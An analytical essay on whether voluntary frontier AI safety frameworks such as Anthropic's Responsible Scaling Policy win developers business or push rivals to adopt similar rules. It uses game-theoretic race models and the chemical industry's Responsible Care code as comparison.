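# Do voluntary AI safety frameworks give a developer a competitive advantage, or press rivals to copy them?

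## What safety frameworks promise, and the two claims made for them

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Its safety framework is a published policy on how it tests its models for severe risks and what safeguards it applies when a test raises concern. Anthropic (2023), the San Francisco company behind the Claude models, published the first in September 2023 and called it the Responsible Scaling Policy, or RSP. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count eleven more companies that have since adopted similar policies. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. No law required the first companies to write these documents, but California, New York and the European Union now require something similar.

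Supporters make two claims for voluntary safety frameworks. The first is that adopting one makes a developer more attractive to buyers, investors and staff. The second is that one firm's higher standard leads its rivals to raise theirs. This is usually called a "race to the top", in contrast to a race to the bottom, in which firms lower their standards so as not to fall behind. Testing either claim requires being precise about what a framework commits a company to, which is narrower than the word "safety" suggests.

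### What a framework contains

Safety frameworks rest on the idea that a model's danger depends partly on its developer's choices. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can use an AI system to build a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers put in place and how they test them. With a framework, developers make some of those choices before the dangerous model exists, when nobody is yet under pressure to meet a launch date.

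The central part of a safety framework is the capability threshold. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defines this as a level of ability, specified beforehand, at which a model's existing safeguards no longer suffice and stronger ones must replace them. One threshold is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Another is the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic.

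Each threshold has two kinds of safeguards. Deployment standards govern how customers and the company's own employees use the model. Security standards protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Tests determine whether a model needs these safeguards. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic must act as though a model has crossed the threshold unless it can show that the model falls well short of it, so inconclusive tests also trigger the safeguards.

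The developer makes most of the decisions. Anthropic writes the thresholds, runs the tests and judges the results, and a Responsible Scaling Officer on its staff oversees compliance. Changes to the original policy needed the approval of the board of directors, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock-market listing, describes the Trust as a body of financially disinterested trustees with the power to elect a majority of the board. Independent review of the company's periodic Risk Reports applies only under narrow conditions, and Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic will "effectively be grading its own homework". Anthropic can also change the thresholds. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updates to two of them, for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical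 weapons.

### From test to release: biological weapons in the 2023 policy

The original RSP, for example, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic placed its models of the time at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it would substantially increase the risk of deliberate catastrophe, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For biological weapons, the baseline was what a malicious person could already do with search engines and textbooks.

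Anthropic excluded other companies' language models from that comparison. It explained in a footnote that a rival having already released something dangerous did not make it acceptable for Anthropic to do the same, and that counting rivals' models would invite a race to the bottom.

The company was to test a model during training each time its "effective compute" grew fourfold, and at least every three months. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that training would have needed without any improvements in method. The tests were to have a safety margin of about six times. If the danger begins at 6 units of effective compute and the warning is set at 1, a model that passes a test just below 1 will be tested again before it grows past 4, and the warning will go off before the model reaches 6. The testers also had to get round the model's training to refuse harmful requests, since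 a thief could remove that training at little cost. The policy counted a model as dangerous if extra training, at less than 1% of the original training cost, would bring out the dangerous ability.

If the warning went off and the ASL-3 security measures were ready, Anthropic would switch them on and carry on training. If they were not ready, it would pause training and examine the model. If the examination showed that the test had been too cautious, the company would write new tests and amend the policy before continuing. If the model was close to the danger level, training would stay paused until the security measures were in place. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock down access to the weights at once, and senior executives would consider deleting them.

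These requirements applied only to training and storing the model. Before releasing it, the developer also had to have world-class experts spend at least many dozens of hours per subject trying, and failing, to get seriously useful help with a weapon from the model while its safeguards were running. The developer would use automated systems to detect attempted misuse and keep records of inputs and outputs for at least 30 days. If a useful ability could not be separated from a dangerous one, as with some biology that matters for cancer research, the policy allowed a restricted release to a small group of vetted researchers. The if-then rule could therefore lead to a general release with filters, a restricted release, or no release until the safeguards improved.

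In 2023, the policy set a pass mark for the ability to act autonomously, success on half of a set of sample tasks, but none for biological weapons, because Anthropic was still developing those tests with outside specialists. This gap later mattered. In its February 2026 post on version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. It could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not establish that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results. Anthropic had nonetheless switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, without being sure that the risk was high enough to require them, and says that it acted as a precaution in such unclear cases.

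### What Anthropic hoped the policy would do

In the February 2026 post, Anthropic also lists four ways it had hoped the RSP would work and assesses each. The first was to force the company itself to build safeguards sooner by making them a condition of launching a model. Anthropic judges that this worked, and points to the classifiers (smaller AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers) it developed to meet the ASL-3 standard.

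Anthropic's second aim was a race to the top, in which announcing its policy would encourage other companies to introduce similar ones, and these might in time become industry standards or inform legislation. Anthropic says this also succeeded, noting that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, some companies built comparable classifiers against bioweapons misuse, and several governments wrote related requirements into law. This is the company's assessment of its own influence, and the order of events does not by itself show that Anthropic's policy caused the later ones.

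The other two hopes depended on persuading people outside the company. Anthropic expected that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would help convince other developers and governments to act too. That mostly failed, because an uncertain test result makes a weak public argument. Anthropic also expected governments to help with safeguards that no company could provide alone, such as protecting weights against the most capable state hackers, but it writes that government action has been slow.

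Only the second hope is about competition, and Anthropic has used the phrase "race to the top" for it in two senses. When Anthropic announced its policy in 2023, the phrase meant what might happen if frontier developers generally adopted such rules. A company that cannot train a larger model until its safeguards are ready has a commercial reason to finish them quickly, so competition would push effort towards safety problems. By 2026 the emphasis had moved to adoption itself, with one company's policy prompting another's. This changes what counts as evidence, because a rival can partly satisfy the later sense by publishing a document, while the earlier one requires companies to actually stop when they reach a threshold.

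### The commercial claim

The argument that a strict safety framework gives a developer a competitive advantage has three parts, each of which could be true without the others. A bank or hospital choosing between similar models might prefer the supplier with the stricter framework because it seems less likely to cause trouble. An investor might think that developer less likely to suffer a ruinous accident or be banned by a regulator. Researchers who worry about AI might join the company, or stay there, even when they could earn more elsewhere.

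Anthropic's message to customers in 2023 was more modest, and more a reassurance than a sales pitch. It said the policy would not alter current uses of Claude or interrupt the availability of its products, and compared it to the testing that car and aircraft makers do before a product goes on sale, "which ultimately benefits customers". That comparison fits an industry-wide standard better than a competitive edge, since a carmaker gains little advantage over rivals from testing that they all do too.

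Anthropic has given investors a mixed message about safety. Shortly before it completed a $450 million funding round in 2023, its president, Daniela Amodei, told Vox that it might be the wrong investment for people who cared only about their return. Its listing documents of October 2026 present its unusual structure as consistent with a commitment to safety, and as a public benefit corporation it must weigh stockholders' financial interests against those of other people its conduct affects. But the newsletter writer thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as playing down the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety. If safety were a strong selling point with investors, one might expect the filing to emphasize that willingness. I think this is only weak evidence, though, because lawyers write such filings with liability in mind.

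### Publishing, enforcing, and promises of other kinds

A developer adopts a framework on paper by publishing it, and in practice by applying safeguards, delays or access limits that require some sacrifice. Publishing requires little of the developer, at least until a test goes badly. Anthropic provided an example of adoption in practice in late 2026, when it postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports Amodei's view that six weeks is a substantial delay in an industry where a few months often separate the leading American companies. Amodei also said that no incident had prompted the decision. The delay shows what a developer can sacrifice by holding to a higher standard, but it does not show that a threshold forced Anthropic to act.

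A single framework can mix firm commitments with aspirations, so two companies that both have one can promise the public quite different things. Since February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) has separated the safeguards that the company will apply whatever its rivals do from those it recommends to the whole industry. The RSP no longer includes the earlier pledge to pause. The version in force from July (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026) opens with the industry recommendations and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared".

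Several other promises are also described as safety but have little to do with catastrophic risk. A usage policy sets rules for customers, while a framework sets rules for the developer. According to Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* (2026), the October 2026 revision of Anthropic's usage policy covers election interference, unauthorised surveillance, high-risk uses in health and finance, and sustained cruelty towards the models. The 2023 RSP lists privacy and product reliability as separate work, and the framework can conflict with privacy because its ASL-3 measures include keeping records of what users type. If a hospital chooses a supplier for its data protection, it is therefore not rewarding the supplier's tests for bioweapons risk.

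Limits on military use cause the most confusion because they attract so much publicity. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays Amodei's list of Anthropic's costly choices. It includes aggressive filtering of biology questions and the delay of a model called Mythos, but also a clash with the US Department of War, support for export controls and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. The filtering is the sort of safeguard that frameworks call for. The clash with the military and the sales restrictions concern who may use the technology and for what, so customers' approval of them would be little evidence of the commercial value of a capability threshold.

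### What each claim predicts

If safety commitments win business, a developer should gain buyers from rivals whose models are similar in quality and price. Revenue growth alone cannot show this, because it also depends on model quality. thezvi attributes Anthropic's slower third quarter of 2026 largely to the quality of its models relative to its rivals', which would have affected revenue with or without a framework. Stronger evidence would be a tender that requires a framework, a buyer who accepts a higher price or more refusals, or a researcher who turns down better pay elsewhere. A developer should also lose buyers or staff when it weakens a commitment. If none leave, the commitment was probably not why they stayed.

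If there is a race to the top, other firms should raise their standards after the leader does, because of the leader, and in ways that pressure from governments or their own engineers would not have brought about anyway. Firms that adopt the standards in practice should also have to give something up. A leader could also influence rivals to lower their standards. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will treat Anthropic's 2026 revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

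A commercial advantage gives competitors a reason to copy the framework, and once they have copied it, buyers no longer have that reason to prefer the leader. Both claims can therefore be true, but the two benefits can't simply be added together. A lasting advantage would suggest that rivals had not fully copied the framework, perhaps because the safeguards were too expensive to match. If they had all copied it, there would be no advantage left to measure, although the leader might have had one for a year or two. The leader can also lose its advantage to rivals that publish a similar framework without enforcing it, if buyers cannot tell the difference, and it would still be paying for its own safeguards. Even if the leader never had an advantage, a law or a government's request could lead rivals to copy its framework.

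Anthropic's stated aims lean towards giving up any competitive advantage its framework provides. In its 2025 policy, the company said that its approach should be "exportable", and it hoped that others would adopt it as an industry standard. Since 2026 it has also promised a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that is demonstrably more effective, provided that the cost is comparable, which leaves open what it would do if the better safeguard cost more.

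## When commitment pays and when rivals copy it: the models

A strict safety framework could give a developer a lasting advantage, a brief one or none at all. The outcome depends on how much enforcement costs, how much business it wins the developer, and how much the industry gains if every developer does the same. A small game between two firms illustrates how these quantities interact. Its numbers are made up, and the real cost of enforcement has to be measured.

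### A game with two firms

Suppose two AI developers each earn 10 when neither enforces a safety commitment. Enforcing one costs a firm c, which covers the safeguards, slower releases and any customers who leave because the model refuses too much. If only one firm commits, it takes sales worth g from the other. If both commit, neither gains g, but each gains b, a shared benefit such as avoiding heavy regulation or an accident that would hurt the whole industry. Part of b is the value of preventing the damage that an "AI Three Mile Island" would do to the reputation of all AI developers, which *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) discusses.

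A firm that commits alone earns 10 − c + g instead of the 10 it would have earned by doing nothing, so committing alone pays if g is greater than c. Its rival then earns 10 − g by holding out or 10 − c + b by copying, so copying pays if g + b is greater than c. The g appears in both conditions because copying wins back the lost sales. If the two firms face the same costs and b is not negative, copying pays whenever committing alone does, so a lasting advantage requires some difference between the firms.

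| g | c | b | One firm commits alone (leader, rival) | Both commit | Where the firms end up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 11, 7 | 8 each | Both commit |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 9, 9 | 11 each | Both commit, or neither does |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 9, 9 | 8 each | Neither commits |
| 3 | 2 for the leader, 4 for the rival | 0 | 11, 7 | 8, 6 | Only the leader commits |

With g = 3, c = 2 and b = 0, the first mover earns 11 and its rival falls to 7. The rival does better by copying, which brings both firms to 8. Standards rise, but each firm earns less than the 10 it started with. If the rival would not have moved on its own, the leader gains 1 for each year its lead lasts and loses 2 for each year afterwards, so the lead must last two-thirds of the whole period for the move to break even. Waiting is also risky, because a firm whose rival moves first earns only 7.

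The outcome is better for safety when g = 1, c = 2 and b = 3. A firm that commits alone earns 9, compared with 10 if nobody commits, so no firm wants to be the only one. But once its rival has committed, a firm earns 11 by copying and only 9 by holding out. Two outcomes are therefore stable, one where everyone commits and earns 11 and one where nobody commits and everyone earns 10. A leader that commits first, visibly and permanently can move the industry from 10 to 11, though it takes a temporary loss. This is probably the most favourable version of the race to the top, and the leader still gains no advantage over its rival.

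Without the shared benefit (g = 1, c = 2, b = 0), a lone committer still earns 9, and a rival's payoff would fall from 9 to 8 if it copied the commitment. A developer might commit anyway out of conviction, but its rivals would not copy it.

The advantage lasts when the rival's costs are higher. If g = 3 and b = 0, and enforcement costs the leader 2 but the rival 4, the rival earns 6 by copying and 7 by not copying, so it accepts the lost sales and the leader keeps earning 11. A developer with better classifiers, or with fewer customers in the fields its filters restrict, could be in the leader's position.

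The gain g from winning a rival's customers is the rival's loss, so it doesn't raise the two firms' combined earnings. Both firms end up better off than they started only if b is greater than c.

### Copying on paper

These results assume that buyers can see which firms enforce their frameworks. Suppose instead that publishing a framework costs 0.2, publishing and enforcing one costs 2 in total, and buyers can't tell the difference. With g = 3 and b = 0, a rival can then win back its customers by publishing alone, earning 9.8 while the enforcer earns 8. The enforcer could save 1.8 by quietly relaxing its safeguards, without losing any customers. If it does, both firms earn 9.8 and neither enforces its framework.

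Paper frameworks can keep spreading even if buyers grow suspicious. If buyers think only one published framework in ten is real, and reduce their reward to match, a firm that publishes one still wins 0.3 from a rival without one, which is more than the 0.2 it costs to publish.

Buyers may struggle to judge how safe an AI system is. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, compare them to people who rely on aviation software they can't inspect. Machine learning models are even harder to assess, because even specialists struggle to explain their decisions. Buyers who can't assess a system's risk can't adjust what they will pay for it. They could wait and see which systems fail, but that is a poor method when the failure might be catastrophic. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, add that a company may also be wrong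 about its own system and underinvest in safety without meaning to deceive anyone.

Economists call an action a signal when it reveals something that outsiders cannot observe directly. A signal works only if firms that lack the quality it reveals don't find it worth imitating. Publishing a framework doesn't meet this condition, because it costs a careless firm no more than a careful one. Visible enforcement can meet it. If g = 3, enforcing openly is worthwhile for a firm that can do it at a cost of 2 but not for one that would have to spend 4, so a buyer who sees enforcement can tell which kind of firm it is. Delays and restricted releases are better signals than internal security because they are easier to see, although a developer may also delay a product because it isn't finished. Such signals show that a developer was willing to pay for a safeguard, but they don't show that the safeguard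 works.

Outside verification addresses faking more directly. Suppose that an inspector detects an unenforced framework with probability d, and that buyers then treat the firm as having no framework. Faking saves 1.8 but risks a loss of 3, so enforcement is more profitable when 3d is greater than 1.8, which means a chance of detection above 60%. If detection also brought a fine of 3, the threshold would fall to 30%. An inspector who checks only that the document exists would never detect faking, so d would be zero.

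Two firms that enforce their frameworks earn 8 each, while two that only publish them earn 9.8 each. An honest firm facing a cheat would want the inspector, but the developers as a group are better off without one unless the shared benefit b exceeds 1.8.

Insurers might do some of this checking. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, lists their tools: premiums that reflect each client's risk, monitoring, and refusal to cover firms that ignore safety standards. In the game, a premium discount of more than 1.8 would make enforcement profitable even if no customer noticed the enforcement. Trout does not expect the market alone to produce this kind of insurer oversight for frontier AI, and proposes a government mandate aimed at catastrophic risks.

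### Races in which caution loses sales

Most models of AI races assume that the careful firm is slower and loses customers, whereas in the cases so far it wins them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a company that delays a release for more testing and risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Losing customers makes g negative in the game. With g = −2, c = 2 and b = 3, two committed firms earn 11 each, but if only one commits, it earns 6 and its rival earns 12. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, because each firm earns more by not committing, whatever its rival does, and both end up with 10.

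Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, study an extreme race of this kind, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI succeeds rather than causing a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

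Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety level s by a small ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one case in n for n teams. The gain and loss balance at s = µ/(en), with s capped at 1.

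If µ = 1.5, skipping every precaution helps a team as much as moving up two-thirds of the range of talent. With two teams and full enmity, the formula then gives a safety level of 0.75 and a 25% chance of disaster. The chance of disaster rises to 70% with five teams at full enmity, and falls to zero with two teams if enmity is halved.

Knowledge makes matters worse. In the same two-team race with full enmity, the chance of disaster rises to 50% if each team knows its own capability, and to about 52% if each knows everyone's. When capabilities are public the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows, so a close second pushes safety down. (At half enmity these figures are about 33% and 30%, so for less hostile teams public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge.)

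The model fits real developers badly in several ways. It assumes a single race and one choice of safety level, whereas companies release AI systems every few months and revise their safeguards as they go. Only the winner's system can do harm in the model, although in reality the second-placed company releases its system too. The model also leaves out customers, so a reputation for care has no value in it, and it can't be used to test whether a safety framework attracts business. It can still show why a race to the bottom might happen.

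*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) does include sales, but assumes that caution reduces them. In its main example, two developers split a market worth 4 each round in proportion to their speed. A safe developer pays 1 for precautions, and an unsafe one works 1.5 times as fast. Two unsafe developers get 2 each, and two safe developers are left with 1 each after paying for precautions. If only one is safe, it is left with 0.6 and its rival gets 2.4. These payoffs match the two-firm game with a starting income of 2, c = 1, g = −0.4 and b = 0.

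In this race, the incentive to be safe comes from the risk of disaster rather than from sales. Whoever finishes first, after about 100 rounds, wins a prize of 10,000, but an unsafe developer may suffer a disaster and lose everything. Under Han and colleagues' formulas, at a speed of 1.5, developers would do better if all were safe when the probability of disaster is between about 33% and 78%, yet the unsafe strategy spreads because it does better against its rivals. Above 78%, safety spreads unaided. Below 33%, unsafe development is the better outcome for everybody in the model. That last result assumes that a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk, an assumption that is hard to accept for a safety framework aimed at weapons that could kill thousands of people.

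Researchers have also run races like this as experiments. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links unsafe choices to a player's position in the race, the opponent's behaviour and first-round momentum. This analysis was exploratory, not preregistered. The race was also short, and the risk fell only on the player who took it. If the pattern holds for companies, a developer is most likely to weaken its safeguards when it has just lost ground, whatever its framework promises. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that language models follow more extreme policies than people do in a race with the same payoffs, so they seem a poor substitute for human players.

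### Pledges, trust and punishment

In Askell and colleagues' account, whether two firms escape the bad outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. A company "cooperates" if it keeps up an acceptable level of investment in responsible development. It will do so if the expected value of cooperating, given the probability p that its rival also cooperates, exceeds the expected value of defecting. With the payoffs of the two-firm game, this condition reduces to g + pb > c. It is the condition for leading when the rival is certain to hold out (p = 0) and for copying when the rival is certain to commit (p = 1). With g = 1, c = 2 and b = 3, a firm should commit if it thinks its rival is more than one-third likely to do the same.

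A published framework can therefore work even if it impresses no customers, by persuading a rival that the developer will answer caution with caution. Askell and colleagues name five things that help companies cooperate: more trust, a larger gain from mutual cooperation, a smaller loss for a company whose cooperation goes unreturned, a smaller gain from exploiting another company's cooperation, and a larger loss when everyone defects. Both gains and losses of trust can build on themselves, so Askell and colleagues recommend opening up AI development to oversight in small steps, so that no single step tempts a company to cheat.

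Askell and colleagues deliberately make the pessimistic assumptions that companies care only about profit and that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, though they note that late entrants sometimes do better. Cooperation is also easier when companies meet repeatedly than in a single round, because they can reward and punish each other. But the analysis may be too optimistic in assuming that all conduct is either cooperation or defection and that each company can tell which one it is seeing. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that in practice it may be unclear whether a company is keeping its word. This is a serious difficulty for safety frameworks, because the developer sets its own thresholds and can rewrite them.

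Han and colleagues add explicit pledges to their race model. Before the race starts, two developers can promise each other to be safe, and the promise takes effect only if both agree. Some developers keep the promise and punish a partner that breaks it, while others keep it but leave the punishing to someone else. Cheats promise safety and then ignore it. Others refuse to promise and either take risks openly or behave safely anyway. Punishment slows both the cheat and the punisher. Over time, developers tend to copy whichever strategy earns the most.

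These pledges work well when punishing a cheat slows the punisher a little and the cheat a lot. Developers that promise, comply and punish cheats then become dominant at moderate levels of risk. At high risk, developers that are safe without any promise become dominant. When punishment slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some cheats survive. Han and colleagues suggest damaging a cheat's public reputation as another penalty, and they find similar results when an outside institution does the punishing.

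Much of the model has no counterpart among frontier developers. A company can publish a framework without a partner, and competitors can't slow its research if it breaks its word. In the model, a developer's partner also learns how it behaved in each round, whereas outsiders may never learn that a real company skipped a test. Some developers in the model are safe only when their partner promises the same, which resembles the competitor-contingent clauses in Anthropic's 2026 policy more than its original policy. Real pledges do need one feature of the model, a penalty for pledgers that cheat. But if penalties fall only on broken promises, a developer can avoid them by promising less, or nothing.

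When universal commitment and no commitment are both stable outcomes, the simplest solution would be for the firms to agree to commit together, but antitrust law may make that difficult. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust action can deter American developers from cooperating on safety even where the fear is unfounded. A joint promise to pause development at a certain threshold, for instance, could look like an agreement to restrict output. Anthropic asked regulators in 2024 to clarify what companies may do together. Legal uncertainty could be one reason developers have published frameworks separately and left rivals to respond, which is a weaker way of coordinating than a contract.

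### When firms can watch each other and respond

Two papers from 2026 examine whether developers might slow down without a contract. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a full pause to top speed. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and of institutions, rises at a steady rate. Whenever the leading firm's capabilities exceed the threshold, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits.

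When the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the two strategies they compare, and when it is high, only restraint survives. In between, the same two firms facing the same danger may end up doing either. Restraint here requires no altruism and no customers who reward it. If both firms' profits would grow by 10% a year at top speed, for example, and safety advances half as fast, then pacing together is worth more to them than racing together once racing carries a disaster rate of more than about 5% a year. (This compares the two joint outcomes. Whether each firm would stick to the slower one is a further condition.)

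In this model, the leader advances to a chosen distance above the safety threshold, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. The rival keeps racing, and the two pause together only once they are level. So a rival that keeps racing while the leader waits has not necessarily rejected the leader's standard. A test of the race to the top would have to look at what the rival does after it catches up.

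Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal capabilities until release, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who find that information increases the danger. The results differ because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they learn about each other, whereas Armstrong's teams choose their safety level only once. Real developers constantly revise their plans, which favours Fudenberg and Koh's more recent model, although a company that learns a competitor is right behind it may still cut a test short.

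Fudenberg and Koh's model handles safeguards less well because safety advances at a fixed rate, which a company can't raise by investing in better filters. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats safety learning the same way. It also assumes two identical competitors, which excludes the case of a developer that keeps its advantage because its safeguards cost less.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers that divide their computing power between customers, safety research and making AI more capable. When the three race, they devote half their computing power to capability and take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would extend this period to 69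 months and cut the risk to 6%.

A voluntary pledge to follow the slower schedule would not hold. A racing developer accepts another month of delay only if it reduces cumulative hazard, the model's running total of risk, by at least 0.083. Of that threshold, 0.075 comes from the better chance of winning the commercial prize by arriving earlier, 0.005 from each developer counting only a third of the danger it creates, and 0.0025 from impatience for future income. If the three developers acted together, they would accept the delay for a reduction of just 0.0025. At the slow pace, an extra month reduces hazard by only that much, so any one of them would gain by speeding up.

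If one developer slows down regardless of what its rivals do, they may slow down too or may speed up. Gan finds that their response to a small slowdown depends on the ratio of the winner's prize to what each company would be worth without it. With N developers, rivals slow down if this ratio is above N(N − 2) and speed up if it is below. The threshold is 0 for two developers, 3 for three and 8 for four, so the more companies there are at the frontier, the larger the prize must be before rivals follow one that slows down. Gan's baseline has three developers and a ratio of exactly 3, so a small slowdown by one has no effect on the others. A larger slowdown does slow them, but only part of the way.

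Gan also distinguishes safeguards from limits on speed. In Gan's model, if a rule raised the share of computing power that every developer devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, the risk in the race would fall from 75% to about 54%. It would fall further if the developers did not respond by racing faster. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but does not limit the pace of development. A framework that can stop training, as the 2023 RSP could, does limit the pace, but one that requires only filters on a finished model leaves developers with the same incentive to hurry.

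These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. The 18 months, the 75% and the three companies come from a worked example by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. Gan assumed that racing companies would spend half their computing power on capability research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that result. The contest's large role therefore partly follows from that assumption, as Gan acknowledges. The developers' payoffs also leave out revenue from customers, so a company that lost the race but sold a trusted product to every hospital in the country would gain nothing from those sales in the model.

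### A model with customers

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) focuses on customers. One company supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The supplier first decides how much to invest in safety, then negotiates fees with the agencies. The agencies can add their own safety training before they compete for travellers.

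The agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits, because fewer accidents lower an agency's costs and help it take business from the others. This resembles the two-firm game with g = 3, c = 2 and b = 0, where each firm has a reason to commit and both end up poorer. The supplier may invest too little, because it recovers only part of the value of its safety work through fees. Even when customers directly benefit from a safer model, the developer may therefore earn too little from them to cover the right amount of safety work.

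This result only partly supports the commercial claim about frameworks. The main version of the model has a single supplier, so an agency cannot switch to a more careful one. Tsoy also restricts the analysis to lower-impact errors, such as toxic language and unqualified advice, and excludes catastrophic risks. A travel agency benefits when its chatbot stops inventing refund rules, but it gains almost nothing when the supplier blocks questions about nerve agents, because the victims of an attack would mostly be other people. Trout makes a similar distinction in the economics of accidents. Market forces give companies a reason to prevent their products from harming their own customers, but little reason to prevent catastrophes that harm outsiders. On this reasoning, g could be large for reliability and close to zero for the safeguards attached to a capability threshold, unless buyers treat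 those safeguards as evidence of reliability.

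## What voluntary safety codes did in other industries

A chemical plant, like an AI model, can badly harm people who are not its operator's customers. American chemical makers responded in 1989 with a voluntary code called Responsible Care, and researchers have since measured its effects on pollution, accidents and share prices. Other comparisons are environmental certificates, nuclear power and car exhaust rules, where auditors, insurers or governments had more power over the companies.

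### The chemical industry after Bhopal

In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The accident damaged the whole industry's reputation. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that favourable opinion of American chemical companies fell from 30% to 14% over the 1980s, and that people who lived far from a plant did not distinguish one company from another. A careful company therefore suffered for its rivals' accidents. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose roughly 180 members produced most of the industry's output, made its safety code, Responsible Care, a condition of membership.

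The code contained ten principles and more than 100 management practices. It required companies to keep reducing waste but didn't specify by how much, so each company set its own target, as AI developers do. Each company also assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association had a policy of expelling persistent offenders, but it had expelled nobody by the time of the study, partly because antitrust law often restricts the penalties that competitors may impose on one another.

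The code spread easily. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop report that chemical industries in 45 countries had adopted versions of it by 2000, and other sectors, such as electricity, based programmes on it. Changes that cost more to make spread less easily, even when they saved money overall. The Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* describes a project at Dow, one of the largest chemical companies, that cut toxic emissions by 37% and saved $5.6 million a year. The environmental group that had worked with Dow then invited 65 other firms to try similar projects, and none accepted.

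### Pollution and accidents

King and Lenox tested whether members of Responsible Care cut their emissions faster than other chemical companies. They used the emissions reports that American factories must file with the government. Their data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted for far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and line of business.

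The companies that joined were larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals, so they had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. They were also dirtier than other companies in the same business. A code can attract such companies because it makes them look like their cleaner rivals and gives them something to cite in their defense after an accident. However, King and Lenox found no sign that dirty firms rushed to join later or that clean ones left.

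After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members relative to their lines of business. The gap was small, about a tenth of a standard deviation in yearly improvement. It lost statistical significance when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, a stricter method that estimates the effect of membership from only the few firms that joined or left during the period. The study is therefore stronger evidence that membership did not speed up improvement than that membership slowed it.

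Total toxic emissions nearly halved over the decade, and most of the acceleration came from companies outside the programme. After 1990, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and about 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have turned public attention towards companies that had not signed it. If so, the code did more to change outsiders than its own members. But the comparison is only between the years before and after 1990, so anything else that changed around then could explain the result. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

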